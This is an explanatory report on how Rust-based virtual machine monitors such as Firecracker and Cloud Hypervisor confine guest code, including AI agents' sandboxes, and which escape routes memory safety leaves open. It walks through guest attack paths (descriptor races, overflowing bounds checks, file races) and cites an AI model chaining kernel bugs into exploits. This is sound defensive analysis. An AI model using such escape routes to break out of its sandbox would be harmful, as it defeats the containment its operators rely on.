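# Memory-safe languages for virtual machine isolation: what Rust-based monitors prevent and what they leave open

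## Virtual machines, memory errors and the case for a safer language

A virtual machine is a software imitation of a computer, running inside a real one. The code inside it, usually a complete operating system and its programs, is the guest. The physical computer and the system software that runs it are the host. Cloud companies rent out virtual machines so that many customers who have no reason to trust each other can share one server. The same isolation makes virtual machines well suited to running AI agents' code. In *Seven Years of Firecracker*, Brooker describes a service at his employer, Amazon Web Services, that gives each AI agent session its own virtual machine for up to eight hours and then destroys the machine. Any harm done by the agent's code should be confined to the guest.

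Much of the confinement happens in the processor. Modern chips run guest code directly but keep it inside the memory set aside for it. The hypervisor, the privileged software that divides the processor and memory among virtual machines, sets those limits. On Linux the hypervisor is KVM. It is part of the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has full power over the machine. *Security Analysis of Encrypted Virtual Machines* (2016) points out that hardware support covers the processor and memory and leaves devices, such as disks and network cards, to software.

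On Linux, an ordinary host program called the virtual machine monitor, or monitor, does most of that work. It imitates the devices and starts the guest by sending KVM requests to create a virtual machine, add virtual processors and run them. *The Definitive KVM (Kernel-based Virtual Machine) API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes these calls. QEMU, the long-established monitor, is written in C. Firecracker, which Amazon released in 2018, and Cloud Hypervisor are newer monitors written in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. Much of the literature uses "hypervisor" for both the monitor and KVM, but Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor replace only the monitor and still rely on KVM's C code.

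### One disk request, layer by layer

Suppose a program in the guest reads one 512-byte sector from its disk. The guest kernel works out the sector's number and passes the request to a driver for virtio, a standard for exchanging disk and network requests between guest and monitor through shared memory. So far everything has happened inside the guest, so a bug here may let one program take over the whole guest but nothing outside it. Brooker counts this among the attractions of virtualization, because the guest kernel can offer its full set of features "with no change to the threat model".

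The driver now writes the request into a queue. Oracle's *Introduction to VirtIO* describes the format. Each entry, called a descriptor, holds a buffer's address, its length, some flags and the number of the next descriptor if the request continues there. One flag marks a buffer that the device may write to. The driver publishes the descriptor's number in a second list, and the device reports finished work in a third. For a read, the guest supplies an address and a length, and the monitor must write the data at that address.

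The guest and the monitor work on the same memory, with no private copy for the monitor, and the guest allocates all the buffers, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Virtio on Linux*. The guest therefore controls every byte of the descriptor. It may supply an invalid address, a nonsensical length or a chain of descriptors that loops back on itself, and one of its virtual processors may change the values while the monitor is reading them. The standard has rules against most of this, but an attacker can run a driver that breaks them, and the danger then lies in how the monitor's code handles what it reads.

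The driver announces the request by writing to an address that the processor intercepts. The processor then stops running the guest and hands control to KVM, an event called an exit. The guest controls when exits happen, which instruction causes them and what the processor's registers hold at that moment. KVM interprets all this with the privileges of the host kernel, so an exploitable bug here can give the guest control of the whole host in one step, whatever language the monitor is written in. The *Security Model* document for gVisor, a sandbox from Google, says that most kernels and hypervisors are written in C, which suits work close to the hardware but is "often prone to security issues".

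KVM then signals the monitor, which reads the descriptor and checks it. The monitor converts the guest's address into an address in its own memory (the guest's entire memory is one region of the monitor's) and works out which part of which host file holds the sector. Almost everything it parses came from the guest. If a bug gives the guest control of this process, the guest has escaped and can do whatever the monitor's account on the host can do, which may be a lot or a little. QEMU's *Security* recommends running the monitor as an unprivileged user, with access only to resources that belong to its own guest. The monitor must still be able to make system calls, which are requests to the host kernel for services. A guest that controls the monitor can make them too, and can look for a second bug in the kernel code that handles them.

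The monitor now makes such a call to read the file, and the host kernel's file system and disk driver carry it out. The guest influences this kernel code indirectly, by choosing the sectors, the number of requests and their timing. A kernel bug that those choices could trigger would again give the guest control of the host.

A single request has by now crossed from the guest to the host kernel, to the monitor, and back to the host kernel. *virtio and vhost architecture part 2* (2021) traces these crossings and explains vhost, a design that saves time by handling the queue in the host kernel. This also moves the code that parses guest-written descriptors into the host kernel, where a bug does the most damage and the monitor's language provides no protection.

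The hardware is the lowest layer. The disk delivers the data, and the processor enforces the boundary around the guest's memory throughout. Because the guest chooses the instructions that the processor runs and can measure how long they take, a flaw in the processor can leak host memory even if all the software is correct. If nothing has gone wrong, the monitor marks the request as finished, an interrupt reaches the guest kernel, and the program gets its 512 bytes.

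### What the attacker has and wants

The threat model assumes an attacker who has full control inside the guest, including its kernel, and wants either to control the host or to read its memory. Success at either is an escape. QEMU's developers likewise place the guest among the things that "may be buggy or malicious". A study of Firecracker's exposure to processor flaws, republished on HackerNoon as *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM*, lists the monitor, KVM and the rest of the host kernel as targets for a guest that attacks its host. Whoever controls the host also controls its other guests, which is why *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026) ranks escape as the most severe threat to clouds with many customers.

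If a guest's own kernel crashes its monitor but does no other harm, QEMU's developers treat the crash as self-inflicted and at most a reason to harden the code, not as a security vulnerability.

It is safer to assume that an attacker controls the whole guest, because the limited account an AI agent often has there is a weak barrier. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's model wrote several working exploits that give an ordinary Linux user administrator access by chaining two, three or sometimes four kernel bugs.

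### Two memory errors and why attackers prize them

To a running program, memory is a long row of numbered bytes. A program is memory-safe if it uses only the bytes it is entitled to, and only while it is entitled to them. C compilers do not generally check this, so memory safety in C depends on the programmer getting every case right.

The disk read above can cause an out-of-bounds write. Suppose the guest supplies a buffer that starts 100 bytes before the end of guest memory and gives its length as 512 bytes. If the monitor checks only that the start lies inside guest memory, the last 412 bytes of the sector land past the boundary and overwrite whatever the monitor keeps there. The guest may well have written that sector earlier, in which case it also chose those bytes.

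A use-after-free occurs when a program uses memory it has already freed. For example, a monitor keeps a small record of where the result of each disk read in progress should go. If the guest resets its disk during a read, the monitor frees the record's memory for other uses. When the read completes, the code that handles completion still has the old address and writes into memory that now holds something else. Each piece of code may look correct on its own, which is part of why reviewers miss these errors.

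Both kinds of error occur even in monitors written in Rust. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of systems for confining AI-written code, lists an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker's virtio code and a use-after-free in Cloud Hypervisor's virtio disk code. Both have 2026 identifiers, and the paper classes both as potential escapes.

Attackers value these errors because a program's memory holds the addresses of code it will run next, along with its data. An attacker who can overwrite one of those addresses may be able to redirect the program and act with all of its rights. The damage does not depend on how important the faulty function is. Carlini and colleagues describe an example in FreeBSD, an operating system written in C. A routine in its file-sharing server accepted up to 400 bytes from a network packet but had room for only 96. The 17-year-old error let anyone on the internet take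 complete control of the machine.

Carlini and colleagues describe a logic bug as a gap between what the code does and what its specification or security model requires. For example, a monitor might open a host file it should refuse to open. This can happen without any memory corruption, so memory-safety rules don't prevent it. The attacker typically gains only what the faulty function can do, though that may be a lot if the function opens files.

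Many memory errors never lead to attacks. Operating systems randomize where code and data sit in memory, so an attacker who can write to memory does not know where to find them, and they have other defenses too. Carlini and colleagues' model found a number of out-of-bounds writes in the Linux kernel, many of which an attacker could trigger remotely. After several thousand scans, it had not exploited any of them over a network. The local exploits that worked required more than one bug.

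### The argument from inevitable bugs

The case against relying on virtual machines is that large programs always contain bugs, some of those bugs will be within a guest's reach, and a sufficiently capable attacker will find one that allows an escape.

Past flaws in QEMU give some support to the case for a safer language. *From Hypervisor to Container* cites memory overflows in two of QEMU's emulated devices, a Cirrus graphics card and an NE2000 network card. In 2015 Jason Geffner, then at the security company CrowdStrike, found a flaw in QEMU's emulated floppy-disk controller that dated from 2004. By 2015, few guests were likely to need a floppy disk.

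The newer evidence about attackers' capability is more worrying. In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues reported a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video library FFmpeg, which human reviewers and automatic testing tools had examined for years. The thousand runs that found the OpenBSD flaw and several dozen other findings cost under $20,000. Turning bugs into attacks has become easier too. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits from flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, whereas an earlier Anthropic model had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

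Still, finding a bug does not guarantee an escape. The OpenBSD flaw only crashes the machine, and Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg one would be hard to exploit. Their most relevant result involves a memory-safe monitor already in production use, which they did not name. The model found an error that lets a malicious guest write outside its bounds into the monitor's memory. This made it easy to crash the monitor, but the model could not build a functional exploit.

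The argument gives good reason to expect bugs, but weaker reason to conclude that an attacker will be able to escape the virtual machine. That conclusion depends on how many of the bugs an attacker can reach give real control, and developers can change that number.

One way to change it is formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification under stated assumptions. The standard example is seL4, a very small kernel that can serve as a hypervisor. Its developers proved that its C code meets its specification, but that proof doesn't cover other programs that run on top of the kernel. *seL4 Microkernel for virtualization use-cases* (2022) proposes designs in which one such program, a monitor, handles the virtio requests. The monitor would need its own proof to justify the same confidence. The paper also suggests connecting virtio to device drivers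 that have proofs. Proofs take a lot of skilled labour, which has mostly limited them to small programs.

It takes less work to write the software in a language that rules out the most common class of dangerous bug. *Asterinas* (2025), which presents an operating system written in Rust, cites an estimate that memory errors account for 60 to 70 per cent of security vulnerabilities in system software written in C. Rust's compiler rejects code that breaks its rules about which part of a program may use a piece of memory and for how long. Programmers get this protection in every new program without having to prove anything about the code.

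Rust leaves some gaps. Monitors need some unsafe Rust, marked sections where the programmer may do things the compiler cannot check for safety, because code that deals with hardware must at some point handle raw addresses. The error in the unnamed monitor was in an operation of this kind. KVM and the rest of the host kernel are still mostly written in C. Even if the estimate is accurate, memory safety would not prevent three or four vulnerabilities in ten, and an attacker may need only one. The estimate also describes system software in general, and the mix of vulnerabilities could be quite different in a small monitor and in the part of it that a guest can reach.

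How much a Rust monitor protects against a capable attacker is therefore an empirical question, and there are several kinds of evidence. The theory of the language shows what the compiler guarantees and under what conditions. Vulnerability counts, reported flaws in Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, and known escapes through KVM show where things have gone wrong in practice. Hackers and AI agents have tried to break out of virtual machines in organised tests, and laboratory researchers have attacked processors running correct code. Cost data for Rust and for proofs help show whether the cheaper option is good value. All of this evidence is partial. Vulnerability counts omit unreported flaws, for example, and a failed escape attempt is evidence mainly about the attacker who made it.

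## What Rust's rules guarantee and where they stop

Rust's compiler applies its memory rules before a program runs and needs no information about the program's purpose. Programmers write most of the information it checks into the types of their variables and functions.

### Ownership, borrowing and lifetimes

Every value in Rust has exactly one owner, usually a variable. Passing a value to a function normally moves ownership there, and the compiler rejects any later use of the old variable. Rust copies small values such as integers instead. *RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a thread that builds a list of numbers and sends it to another thread. After sending the list, the first thread can no longer use it, so the two threads cannot both write to it. The compiler also inserts code that frees a value's memory when its owner goes out of scope, so programmers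 rarely free memory by hand and have few chances to free it twice or too early.

A program can also borrow a value through a reference, which avoids moving ownership back and forth for every small operation. A shared reference normally allows only reading, and any number of them may exist at once. A mutable reference allows writing, and while it is in use nothing else may read or write the value. As Jung and colleagues explain, errors such as use-after-free depend on having two ways to access the same memory and changing it through one of them. The borrowing rules forbid that combination.

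Each reference also has a lifetime, the stretch of the program during which it may be used. The compiler checks that the value it refers to stays in place for at least that long. The compiler usually infers lifetimes, but a programmer can specify in a function's type that the returned reference must not outlast the one passed in.

These rules do not help with an index supplied while the program is running, because the compiler cannot determine in advance whether the list will be long enough. Rust therefore checks such an index against the list's length at run time, unless the compiler can determine that the check is unnecessary. If the index is too large, the program panics, which means it stops what it was doing in a controlled way.

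### One example in C and in Rust

Suppose a monitor keeps a table with one status byte for each disk request in progress. A guest supplies two numbers: `n`, the length it wants the table to have, and `i`, the index of the entry to mark as done. In C the code might read:

```c
uint8_t *slot = &table[i];
table = realloc(table, n);
*slot = DONE;
```

A C compiler will build this code, perhaps with a warning, despite its two errors. First, the code never checks `i` against the table's length, so a large value makes `slot` point past the end. Second, `realloc`, which resizes a block of memory, may move the table and free the old block, which would make the last line a use-after-free. `realloc` can often grow the table in place, so the code may pass its tests for years. When it does go wrong, the monitor keeps running with one byte changed in memory that belongs to something else.

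A direct translation into Rust does not compile:

```rust
let slot = &mut table[i];
table.resize(n, 0);
*slot = DONE;
```

The first line borrows the table mutably, and the last line still needs that borrow. Resizing needs a mutable reference of its own, so the compiler reports an error at the second line. The programmer has to resize the table first and look up the entry afterwards:

```rust
table.resize(n, 0);
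table[i] = DONE;
```

This compiles, and the run-time check catches the other error. If the guest sends a length of 8 and an index of 20, the same two steps in C would write 12 bytes past the end of the table. The Rust program compares 20 with 8 and panics, which crashes part or all of the guest's own monitor but corrupts nothing. A more careful programmer would use a lookup that returns an error, so that the monitor could refuse the request and keep running.

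### The RustBelt theorem

It is not obvious that these rules are enough. Some programs need several threads to change the same data. A mutex, or lock, makes this safe by having the threads take turns, but Rust's basic rules would forbid it. The standard library provides mutexes by using unsafe code internally and offering callers an interface that is supposed to be safe. By 2018, people had found errors both in the type system and in libraries of this kind. Some of the subtler errors arose only when a program used two apparently safe libraries together.

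Jung and colleagues produced the first machine-checked safety proof for a realistic subset of Rust, including its mixture of safe and unsafe code. The standard method for proving a language safe assumes a fixed set of typing rules, which does not suit a language in which any library may add a type with unsafe code inside. They therefore gave every type a meaning in logic. For a type T, one formula states what a thread t must have in order to own a value v:

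⟦T⟧.own(t, v)

Another states what the thread needs in order to hold a shared reference to a value of type T at memory location ℓ for the lifetime κ:

⟦T⟧.shr(κ, t, ℓ)

For an integer, the sharing formula grants permission to read. For a mutex, it describes two possible states. Either the lock's flag is set and the thread that took the lock has the content, or the flag is clear and the content is available to the next thread to take the lock.

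The fundamental theorem says that each of the language's typing rules is true under these meanings. It follows that safe code which passes the type checker also has the logical property its type describes, and that it can be combined with unsafe code that someone has shown to have that property by other means. The adequacy theorem then connects the logic to what programs do. If a complete program has the right logical property, no execution of it gets stuck. "Stuck" has a technical meaning here: the model is set up so that a program which makes an invalid memory access, or contains a data race, can reach a state from which no further step is defined. (A data race is two threads using the same memory at once, without coordination, when at least one is writing.)

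Together, the two theorems guarantee that a program has no invalid memory accesses or data races if it meets two conditions. All the code outside the unsafe libraries must pass the type checker, and each unsafe library must behave as the types in its interface specify, whatever safe code calls it. Jung and colleagues proved that versions of ten widely used pieces of library code, including mutexes, meet the second condition. Their work also exposed a bug in the standard library, which had allowed several threads to share the object that represents a held lock even when the data behind the lock was of a type that only one thread at a time can use safely.

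The theorem applies to λRust, a simplified language that Jung and colleagues designed to resemble one of the compiler's internal forms. It leaves out traits, which are interfaces that many types can share, and trait objects, which let a program choose among those types while it runs. It also leaves out the weaker kinds of atomic memory operation that real libraries use for speed, the clean-up that follows a panic, and automatic destruction of values. The proof does not cover whether the compiler enforces the rules correctly. It also assumes that every write to memory comes from the program's own code, which is not true of a monitor.

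### What later work has added

*Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound* (Sim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) collects 30 reports, most of them filed between January 2022 and September 2025, of programs that the compiler accepted and arguably should have rejected. Eleven of these could lead to memory errors, and four of those were still unfixed in version 1.93.0. Eight of the eleven came from missing lifetime checks. In one, a program can pass a short-lived reference through a function pointer and get back a reference that the compiler treats as valid for the whole run. That report duplicates one from 2015. Six of the eleven involve trait objects, which λRust does not model.

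These compiler bugs matter much less to a monitor than to a service that accepts Rust source code from strangers and relies on the compiler to confine it. A guest supplies data, not Rust source code, so it cannot deliberately trigger a compiler bug. The monitor's developers would have to write one of these odd combinations of features by accident. Sim and colleagues found that most of the bugs had existed since the relevant feature was introduced and took a long time to be discovered, which suggests that ordinary code seldom triggers them.

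*Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) describes RustBelt as the result that lets later work assume that safe code is memory-safe and concentrate on correctness or on selected unsafe fragments. RustHornBelt, cited in *Annotating and Auditing the Safety Properties of Unsafe Rust* (2025), extends RustBelt's approach towards proving that programs containing unsafe code compute the right results. *A Complete, Formal Semantics for Rust Source Code* (2026) defines the meaning of Rust code as programmers write it, whereas RustBelt and most other models use something closer to the compiler's internal form. But it covers only safe Rust and omits type checking and borrow checking, so it does not replace the RustBelt result.

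The condition about libraries applies even with these additions. Apart from rare compiler bugs, a monitor's developers can rely on the compiler to check their safe code, but someone still has to show that the unsafe code meets its obligation.

### What the unsafe keyword does

A common belief is that `unsafe` turns Rust's checks off. Klabnik, in *You can't "turn off the borrow checker" in Rust*, starts from a short program that takes a shared reference to a number, then a mutable one, and then prints the number through the first. The compiler rejects it, and wrapping the code in an `unsafe` block makes no difference. According to the Rust Project's *Unsafe Rust*, a chapter of the language's official textbook, the keyword only adds five abilities. The programmer may:

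- read or write through a raw pointer, which is a bare memory address with no lifetime attached
- call a function marked unsafe, as most functions written in C are
- use a global variable that can change
- declare that a type meets the conditions of an unsafe trait
- read a field of a union, a piece of memory that can hold several different types

Undefined behaviour is the term for actions that a program must never take, such as writing through a pointer to freed memory. The compiler optimises code on the assumption that these actions never occur. If one does, the entire program is affected, according to the Rust Reference's *Behavior considered undefined*. Writing `unsafe` transfers the job of preventing these actions from the compiler to the programmer, but they are still forbidden.

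The programmer does not have a complete set of rules for that job. The Rust Reference says that its list of undefined behaviour may grow or shrink, that there is no formal model of what unsafe code may do, and that the exact rules on overlapping pointers are still undecided. A formalisation called MiniRust does cover unsafe code, but Rust has no official one.

A faulty memory access must happen within an `unsafe` block, which the textbook also says makes bugs easier to track down, but the mistake that causes it can be in safe code outside the block. The textbook's example is a standard function that splits a list in two at a given position and returns a mutable reference to each half. The halves do not overlap, but the compiler rejects a safe version because it mutably borrows the same list twice. The library therefore checks in safe code that the position lies within the list, then uses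 raw pointers in an `unsafe` block to make the split. If that check were wrong, the bad access would happen inside the block because of a mistake outside it, so a reviewer has to read both.

Even so, unsafe Rust is easier to review than C, where the whole program has these abilities. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that a line of unsafe Rust is much less bug-prone than a line of C. He thinks likely reasons are the checks that still apply in unsafe code, the habit of confining such code and the extra scrutiny it gets.

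### Memory that the guest can change

A monitor's developers can minimize unsafe code but cannot eliminate it, in large part because the guest can change its own memory while the monitor is reading it.

Memory that another program can change at any time breaks the guarantees of Rust references. A shared reference guarantees that the data will stay the same while the reference is in use, and a mutable reference guarantees that nothing else is using the data. *shared_buffer/lib.rs* (2018), part of Google's Fuchsia operating system, deals with memory shared between programs that do not trust each other. It notes that the compiler may write a value to memory, read it back later and assume it has the same type of content as before. If the other program has changed the bytes in between, the result is undefined behaviour.

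Suppose the monitor checks that a descriptor's length is at most 512 and then copies that many bytes. If the descriptor is in guest memory, the guest can raise the length to 5,000 after the check, and the monitor will copy 5,000 bytes if it reads the field again. This can happen even when the source code appears to read the field only once. If the code uses a reference, the compiler may read the memory twice, because it is allowed to assume that both reads will return the same value.

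Shared memory also creates a risk in the other direction. A compiler that assumes a program has exclusive use of some memory may store temporary values there, as long as this doesn't change the program's behavior. Fuchsia's developers point out that the other side can read these values, which might be secret. In a monitor, this would let the guest read host data even if every line of the source code looked harmless.

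The host kernel causes a related problem. To read a disk sector, the monitor gives the kernel an address and a length, and the kernel writes the data there. The compiler cannot check that these match a real buffer, because they are passed to outside code as plain numbers. With io_uring, a Linux interface that crosvm and other monitors can use for disk access, the kernel may also fill a buffer long after the call requesting the data has returned. If the monitor has freed the buffer by then, the kernel's write is a use-after-free that the borrow checker cannot detect.

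### How wrappers confine the problem

The usual remedy is to put the raw pointers in a small library and give the rest of the monitor a safe interface to it. The rust-vmm project, which makes shared components for Rust monitors, has such a library for guest memory. docs.rs' *Crate vm_memory* lists boot loaders, virtual device drivers and the host side of virtio among the components that can use it. Under the rules in docs.rs' *Module volatile_memory*, code that handles such memory must never create a reference to it and must always use volatile reads and writes. The compiler may not skip a volatile access or move it around other volatile accesses.

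In the disk read where the guest supplied a 512-byte buffer starting 100 bytes before the end of its memory, the monitor's disk code passes the buffer's address and length to the library to request a slice. A slice is an object that represents a stretch of guest memory. The library checks the whole range and returns an error because it extends past the end of the guest's memory. If the range is valid, the disk code gets a slice that it can copy into or out of, and each copy is checked against the slice's length. The disk code never handles a pointer itself, so it needs no unsafe code.

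A guest can put any bytes in its memory, so the types read from it also matter. A Rust boolean must be stored as 0 or 1, and even producing one that holds 7 is undefined behaviour. The library therefore has a trait for types that are safe to fill with arbitrary bytes, such as plain integers, and reads only those types directly from guest memory. Implementing the trait for a new type is one of the five unsafe abilities, so a programmer has to vouch that the type is safe.

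crosvm, a monitor written in Rust for Google's ChromeOS, uses similar types. crosvm's *Architecture* forbids access to mapped memory through Rust references and recommends its own slices for safe wrappers around the system calls that read and write files. The wrapper takes the address and the length from the same slice, so the two cannot disagree.

A wrapper cannot stop a programmer from reading the guest's length field twice. The safe pattern is to copy the field into private memory once, then check and use the copy. If the programmer forgets and the second value is too large, the next slice operation will fail its own bounds check, causing an error or a panic instead of the memory corruption that would have occurred in C.

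The weak point is the wrapper itself. *A Trace-based Approach for Code Safety Analysis* (2025) gives a definition of what a safe function *f* with unsafe code inside must achieve, which in slightly simplified form is:

for every program P, if P calls *f* and contains no other unsafe code, then P has no undefined behaviour.

This requirement is demanding because it covers "every program". A function that works correctly for all its current callers is still unsound if some possible safe caller could make it misbehave. In a monitor, the guest also controls many of the values that callers pass in.

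Suppose a guest-memory library checked a range by adding the start address to the length and comparing the sum with the size of guest memory. A large enough length would make the sum wrap round to a small number and pass the check. A guest could then write out of bounds through the disk, network or console code, even if all of that code were written in safe Rust. Fuchsia's library guards against this by using an addition that reports overflow. *UnsafeChecker* (2026), a tool that looks for unsound wrappers, has to reconstruct facts about ownership and validity that raw pointers do not carry. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) uses AI agents to look for the same kind of fault in Rust interfaces to other software, and attackers can presumably do the same.

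Concentrating the dangerous code in one library is still worthwhile, because a few thousand lines that many companies depend on will get more careful review than pointer arithmetic spread over every device. But no proof covers such a library yet. RustBelt's model has no volatile accesses and no outside party that writes to memory, and Jung and colleagues did not verify any guest-memory libraries. Confidence in these wrappers rests on review, testing and knowledge of how the compiler behaves in practice.

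### Bugs that memory safety permits

The Rust Project's *What Unsafe Rust Can Do* defines safety narrowly, counting deadlocks, memory leaks, integer overflow and deleting the production database as "safe". It also states that Rust prevents data races but not race conditions in general, where the outcome depends on which of two events happens first. The bugs in the table could all occur in a monitor with no unsafe code and a perfect compiler.

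| Kind of bug | Example in a monitor | What the guest may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong check | It checks where a disk request starts but not where it ends, on a storage device that several guests share | Another guest's data |
| Time-of-check race on a file | It confirms that a path leads to a harmless file, and an attacker swaps in a link before it opens the path | Access to a host file |
| Confused privileges | It runs as administrator and opens whatever file name the guest supplies | The administrator's access |
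| Crash | A guest-supplied index is too large and the monitor panics | An outage, usually only its own |
| Resource exhaustion | The guest asks for a table with ten billion entries | Slower or failed service for its neighbours |
| Timing leak | It compares an access token byte by byte and stops at the first mismatch | The token, one byte at a time |

The file race and the confused privileges are the most serious threats to isolation. If they expose a file that the host later runs or uses as configuration, the guest can take control of the host without corrupting memory. Running the monitor under a restricted account limits the damage, as it does with memory errors.

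Some bugs that Rust permits are harmless alone but can help an attacker exploit other bugs. The Rust Project's *Behavior not considered unsafe* includes leaks that expose randomised memory addresses. Randomisation helps make an out-of-bounds write hard to exploit, so a safe function that leaks an address to the guest could give an attacker what they need to exploit a bug in unsafe code. According to the same page, arithmetic overflow must cause a panic in builds with debugging checks on, but the number may wrap silently in other builds. The next bounds check limits the harm in safe code, but there may be no such check before the number is used with a raw pointer.

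### Memory safety and full correctness

Memory safety is the same property for every program, so a compiler can check most of it without a description of what the program is for. Functional correctness means that a program does what its own specification says for every permitted input, so somebody has to write that specification before anyone can check it.

A specification for the disk read might require that, if the requested sector belongs to the guest's disk and the buffer lies within the guest's memory, the buffer ends up holding that sector's bytes and nothing else changes. Otherwise, the request must fail and leave the guest's memory unchanged. A monitor that always returned sector 0, or one that returned another customer's sector, would violate this specification but still be memory-safe.

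A proof that the monitor met its specification would rule out the wrong check in the table. The proof would also have to establish memory safety, even for C code, because a stray write could change any value the rest of the proof relied on. seL4's developers produced such a proof for their kernel. Jung and colleagues note that several systems designed for full functional verification need far more manual proof or annotation than Rust does.

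A proof also covers only what is in its specification. If the specification for the disk read does not include timing, a monitor could satisfy it and still leak an access token through its response time.

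## How Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and similar monitors are built

Firecracker's developers started from a copy of crosvm, Google's Rust monitor for ChromeOS, and deleted more than half of the code, according to the slides for their 2020 conference talk, *Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications*. The two projects soon diverged because they had different customers. According to *Building the virtualization stack of the future with rust-vmm*, crosvm isolates Linux applications on ChromeOS, while Firecracker runs code from many customers side by side.

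That code is mostly "serverless", meaning a customer supplies a small program and the provider decides when and where to run it. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes how providers thought they had to choose between virtual machines, which isolated customers well but used too much memory and started slowly, and containers, which had low overhead but shared the host's kernel. According to *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020), Amazon had been giving each customer its own virtual machine and running that customer's programs in containers inside it.

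Amazon wanted a smaller monitor so that it could fit more Lambda functions on each server. According to the slides, one of its servers had 384 GB of memory and the smallest function used 128 MB, so about 3,000 could fit if the monitors took up almost no memory. A monitor that emulates few devices gives an attacker less to work with, but it also starts faster and needs less memory, which would have been good reason for Amazon to cut the device list even without the security benefit.

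### A short list of devices

*What Is a Firecracker microVM?*, from the hosting company Fly.io, lists six devices: a network card, a disk, a direct channel between guest and host, a source of random numbers, a serial console, and a minimal keyboard controller that passes on reboot and shutdown signals. Firecracker has no BIOS, the firmware that normally starts a computer, because it loads the guest's kernel straight into memory. Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) adds that Firecracker leaves out USB, displays, speakers and microphones, which its workloads do not need.

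Firecracker gives the guest a block device, which is a disk presented as a row of numbered blocks, while some monitors let the guest share a directory of host files. The MIT lecture notes *Containers and virtual machines* (2025) call the block device a stronger boundary. The host only has to read or write block number *n*, whereas sharing a file system would require it to correctly handle directories, links, files of varying length, and operations such as renaming and moving.

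The list covers only the devices that Firecracker itself emulates. KVM provides the guest's interrupt controllers and a timer inside the host kernel because, as *how aws firecracker works a deep dive* (2019) explains, handling them there is faster than switching to the monitor each time. The guest can also reach these devices, which are written in C.

The guest also needs a way to find and use its virtio devices. By default, Firecracker uses memory-mapped I/O, which gives each device a range of addresses that serve as its control registers. Most physical servers use PCI, a more complex scheme in which the operating system discovers devices on a bus and configures them. Firecracker's 2020 design had no PCI, but later versions offer it as an option. The out-of-bounds write that *AI Code Sandboxes* lists for Firecracker is in this newer PCI code.

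Firecracker has grown in other ways. Amazon Science counted 50,000 lines of code in 2020, and *AI Code Sandboxes* counted 85,000 in 2026. Some of the difference may come from how each counted, but Firecracker has also gained features. One is the snapshot, a saved copy of a running guest's memory and device state from which Firecracker can start any number of clones. Brooker describes how Amazon's Aurora DSQL database uses snapshots to start a fresh copy of PostgreSQL much faster than by booting it.

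### One process, a few threads and a filter

Each Firecracker process runs one virtual machine. Browserbase's *what is firecracker*, which follows the project's design document, describes three kinds of thread in that process. One thread receives commands from the host's management software through a local socket, and another emulates the devices. Each virtual processor also has its own thread, which uses KVM to run the guest until an event needs handling, handles it and then resumes the guest.

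The guest's code runs on threads in the monitor's process. Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023), in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms*, point out that the hardware still gives the guest a separate address space, so it cannot directly read the monitor's memory. The monitor's own threads have no such barrier between them, so a guest that gains control of the disk code controls the whole monitor.

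The system calls open to the captured monitor limit what it can do next. Linux has more than 350. Through a mechanism called seccomp, a process can give the kernel a list of the calls it needs, and the kernel checks every later call against that list. Anjali and colleagues found 36 calls on Firecracker's list in version 0.19.1, compared with all but 44 for an ordinary Docker container. Firecracker could also check a call's arguments, which matters for a call such as `ioctl` because that single entry on the list gives access to many different commands in the kernel and its drivers.

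By 2026 the list had grown to 55 calls in the build that *AI Code Sandboxes* examined, and the filter was active on every thread. The monitor used only 13 of them while running two test programs, a trivial one and a Python data-analysis job, but an attacker can use all 55, subject to the limits on arguments.

A monitor limited to a short list of calls can still rely on a lot of host kernel code. Anjali and colleagues recorded which lines of the Linux kernel ran during four ten-minute workloads. Out of about 806,000 lines, the workloads executed 63,163 when run directly on the host, 77,392 in Firecracker and 90,595 in Linux containers. Adding a second kernel inside the guest therefore increased the host kernel code in use by over a fifth. The workloads were ordinary programs, and the count does not measure how much of that code a hostile guest could steer.

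### The jailer

A separate program called the jailer starts Firecracker. It needs administrator rights to do its work, and it gives them up before the monitor runs. The account of the official documentation in *The jailer* (2021) and the description by Anjali and colleagues give roughly this sequence:

1. The jailer puts the process into control groups, which Linux uses to limit a process's share of resources such as processor time and memory.
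2. It makes one directory the process's entire file system and detaches the host's real one.
3. It creates the device files for KVM and for networking inside that directory and gives an unprivileged account ownership of them.
4. It joins a separate network environment if the operator has set one up.
5. It switches to the unprivileged account and replaces itself with Firecracker.

Firecracker then applies its system-call filter. If a guest later takes over the monitor, it runs in a nearly empty directory under an account with few rights. That directory must contain the KVM device file, because the monitor needs it to run a guest, so a compromised monitor can still send KVM any command the filter allows.

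AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) calls the jailer a second line of defence in case a user escapes from the microVM. The bulletin concerns a flaw in the jailer, which has administrator rights and so adds some risk of its own. None of this protection depends on Rust. The Linux kernel enforces the restrictions, and an operator could impose the same ones on a monitor written in C.

An operator can also leave these protections out. *AI Code Sandboxes* installed several products for running AI-written code and inspected their default settings. In both the self-hosted version of E2B, which uses Firecracker, and arrakis, which uses Cloud Hypervisor, the monitor ran as root on the host with every privilege Linux can grant. The E2B process did have Firecracker's filter and a setting that stops it from acquiring new privileges, but a guest that took it over would still have started with far more privileges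 than Amazon's design intends. E2B's hosted service may well be set up differently. Resource limits are also up to the operator, since Firecracker comes with no particular control-group rules, as Weissman and colleagues note.

### Cloud Hypervisor and its wider set of features

Cloud Hypervisor also aims for a small attack surface, but it has to run virtual machines that a cloud customer might keep for months. According to its project description, it can add processors, memory and PCI devices to a running guest and move a guest between physical machines. Intel, where the project began, lists both Windows and Linux guests.

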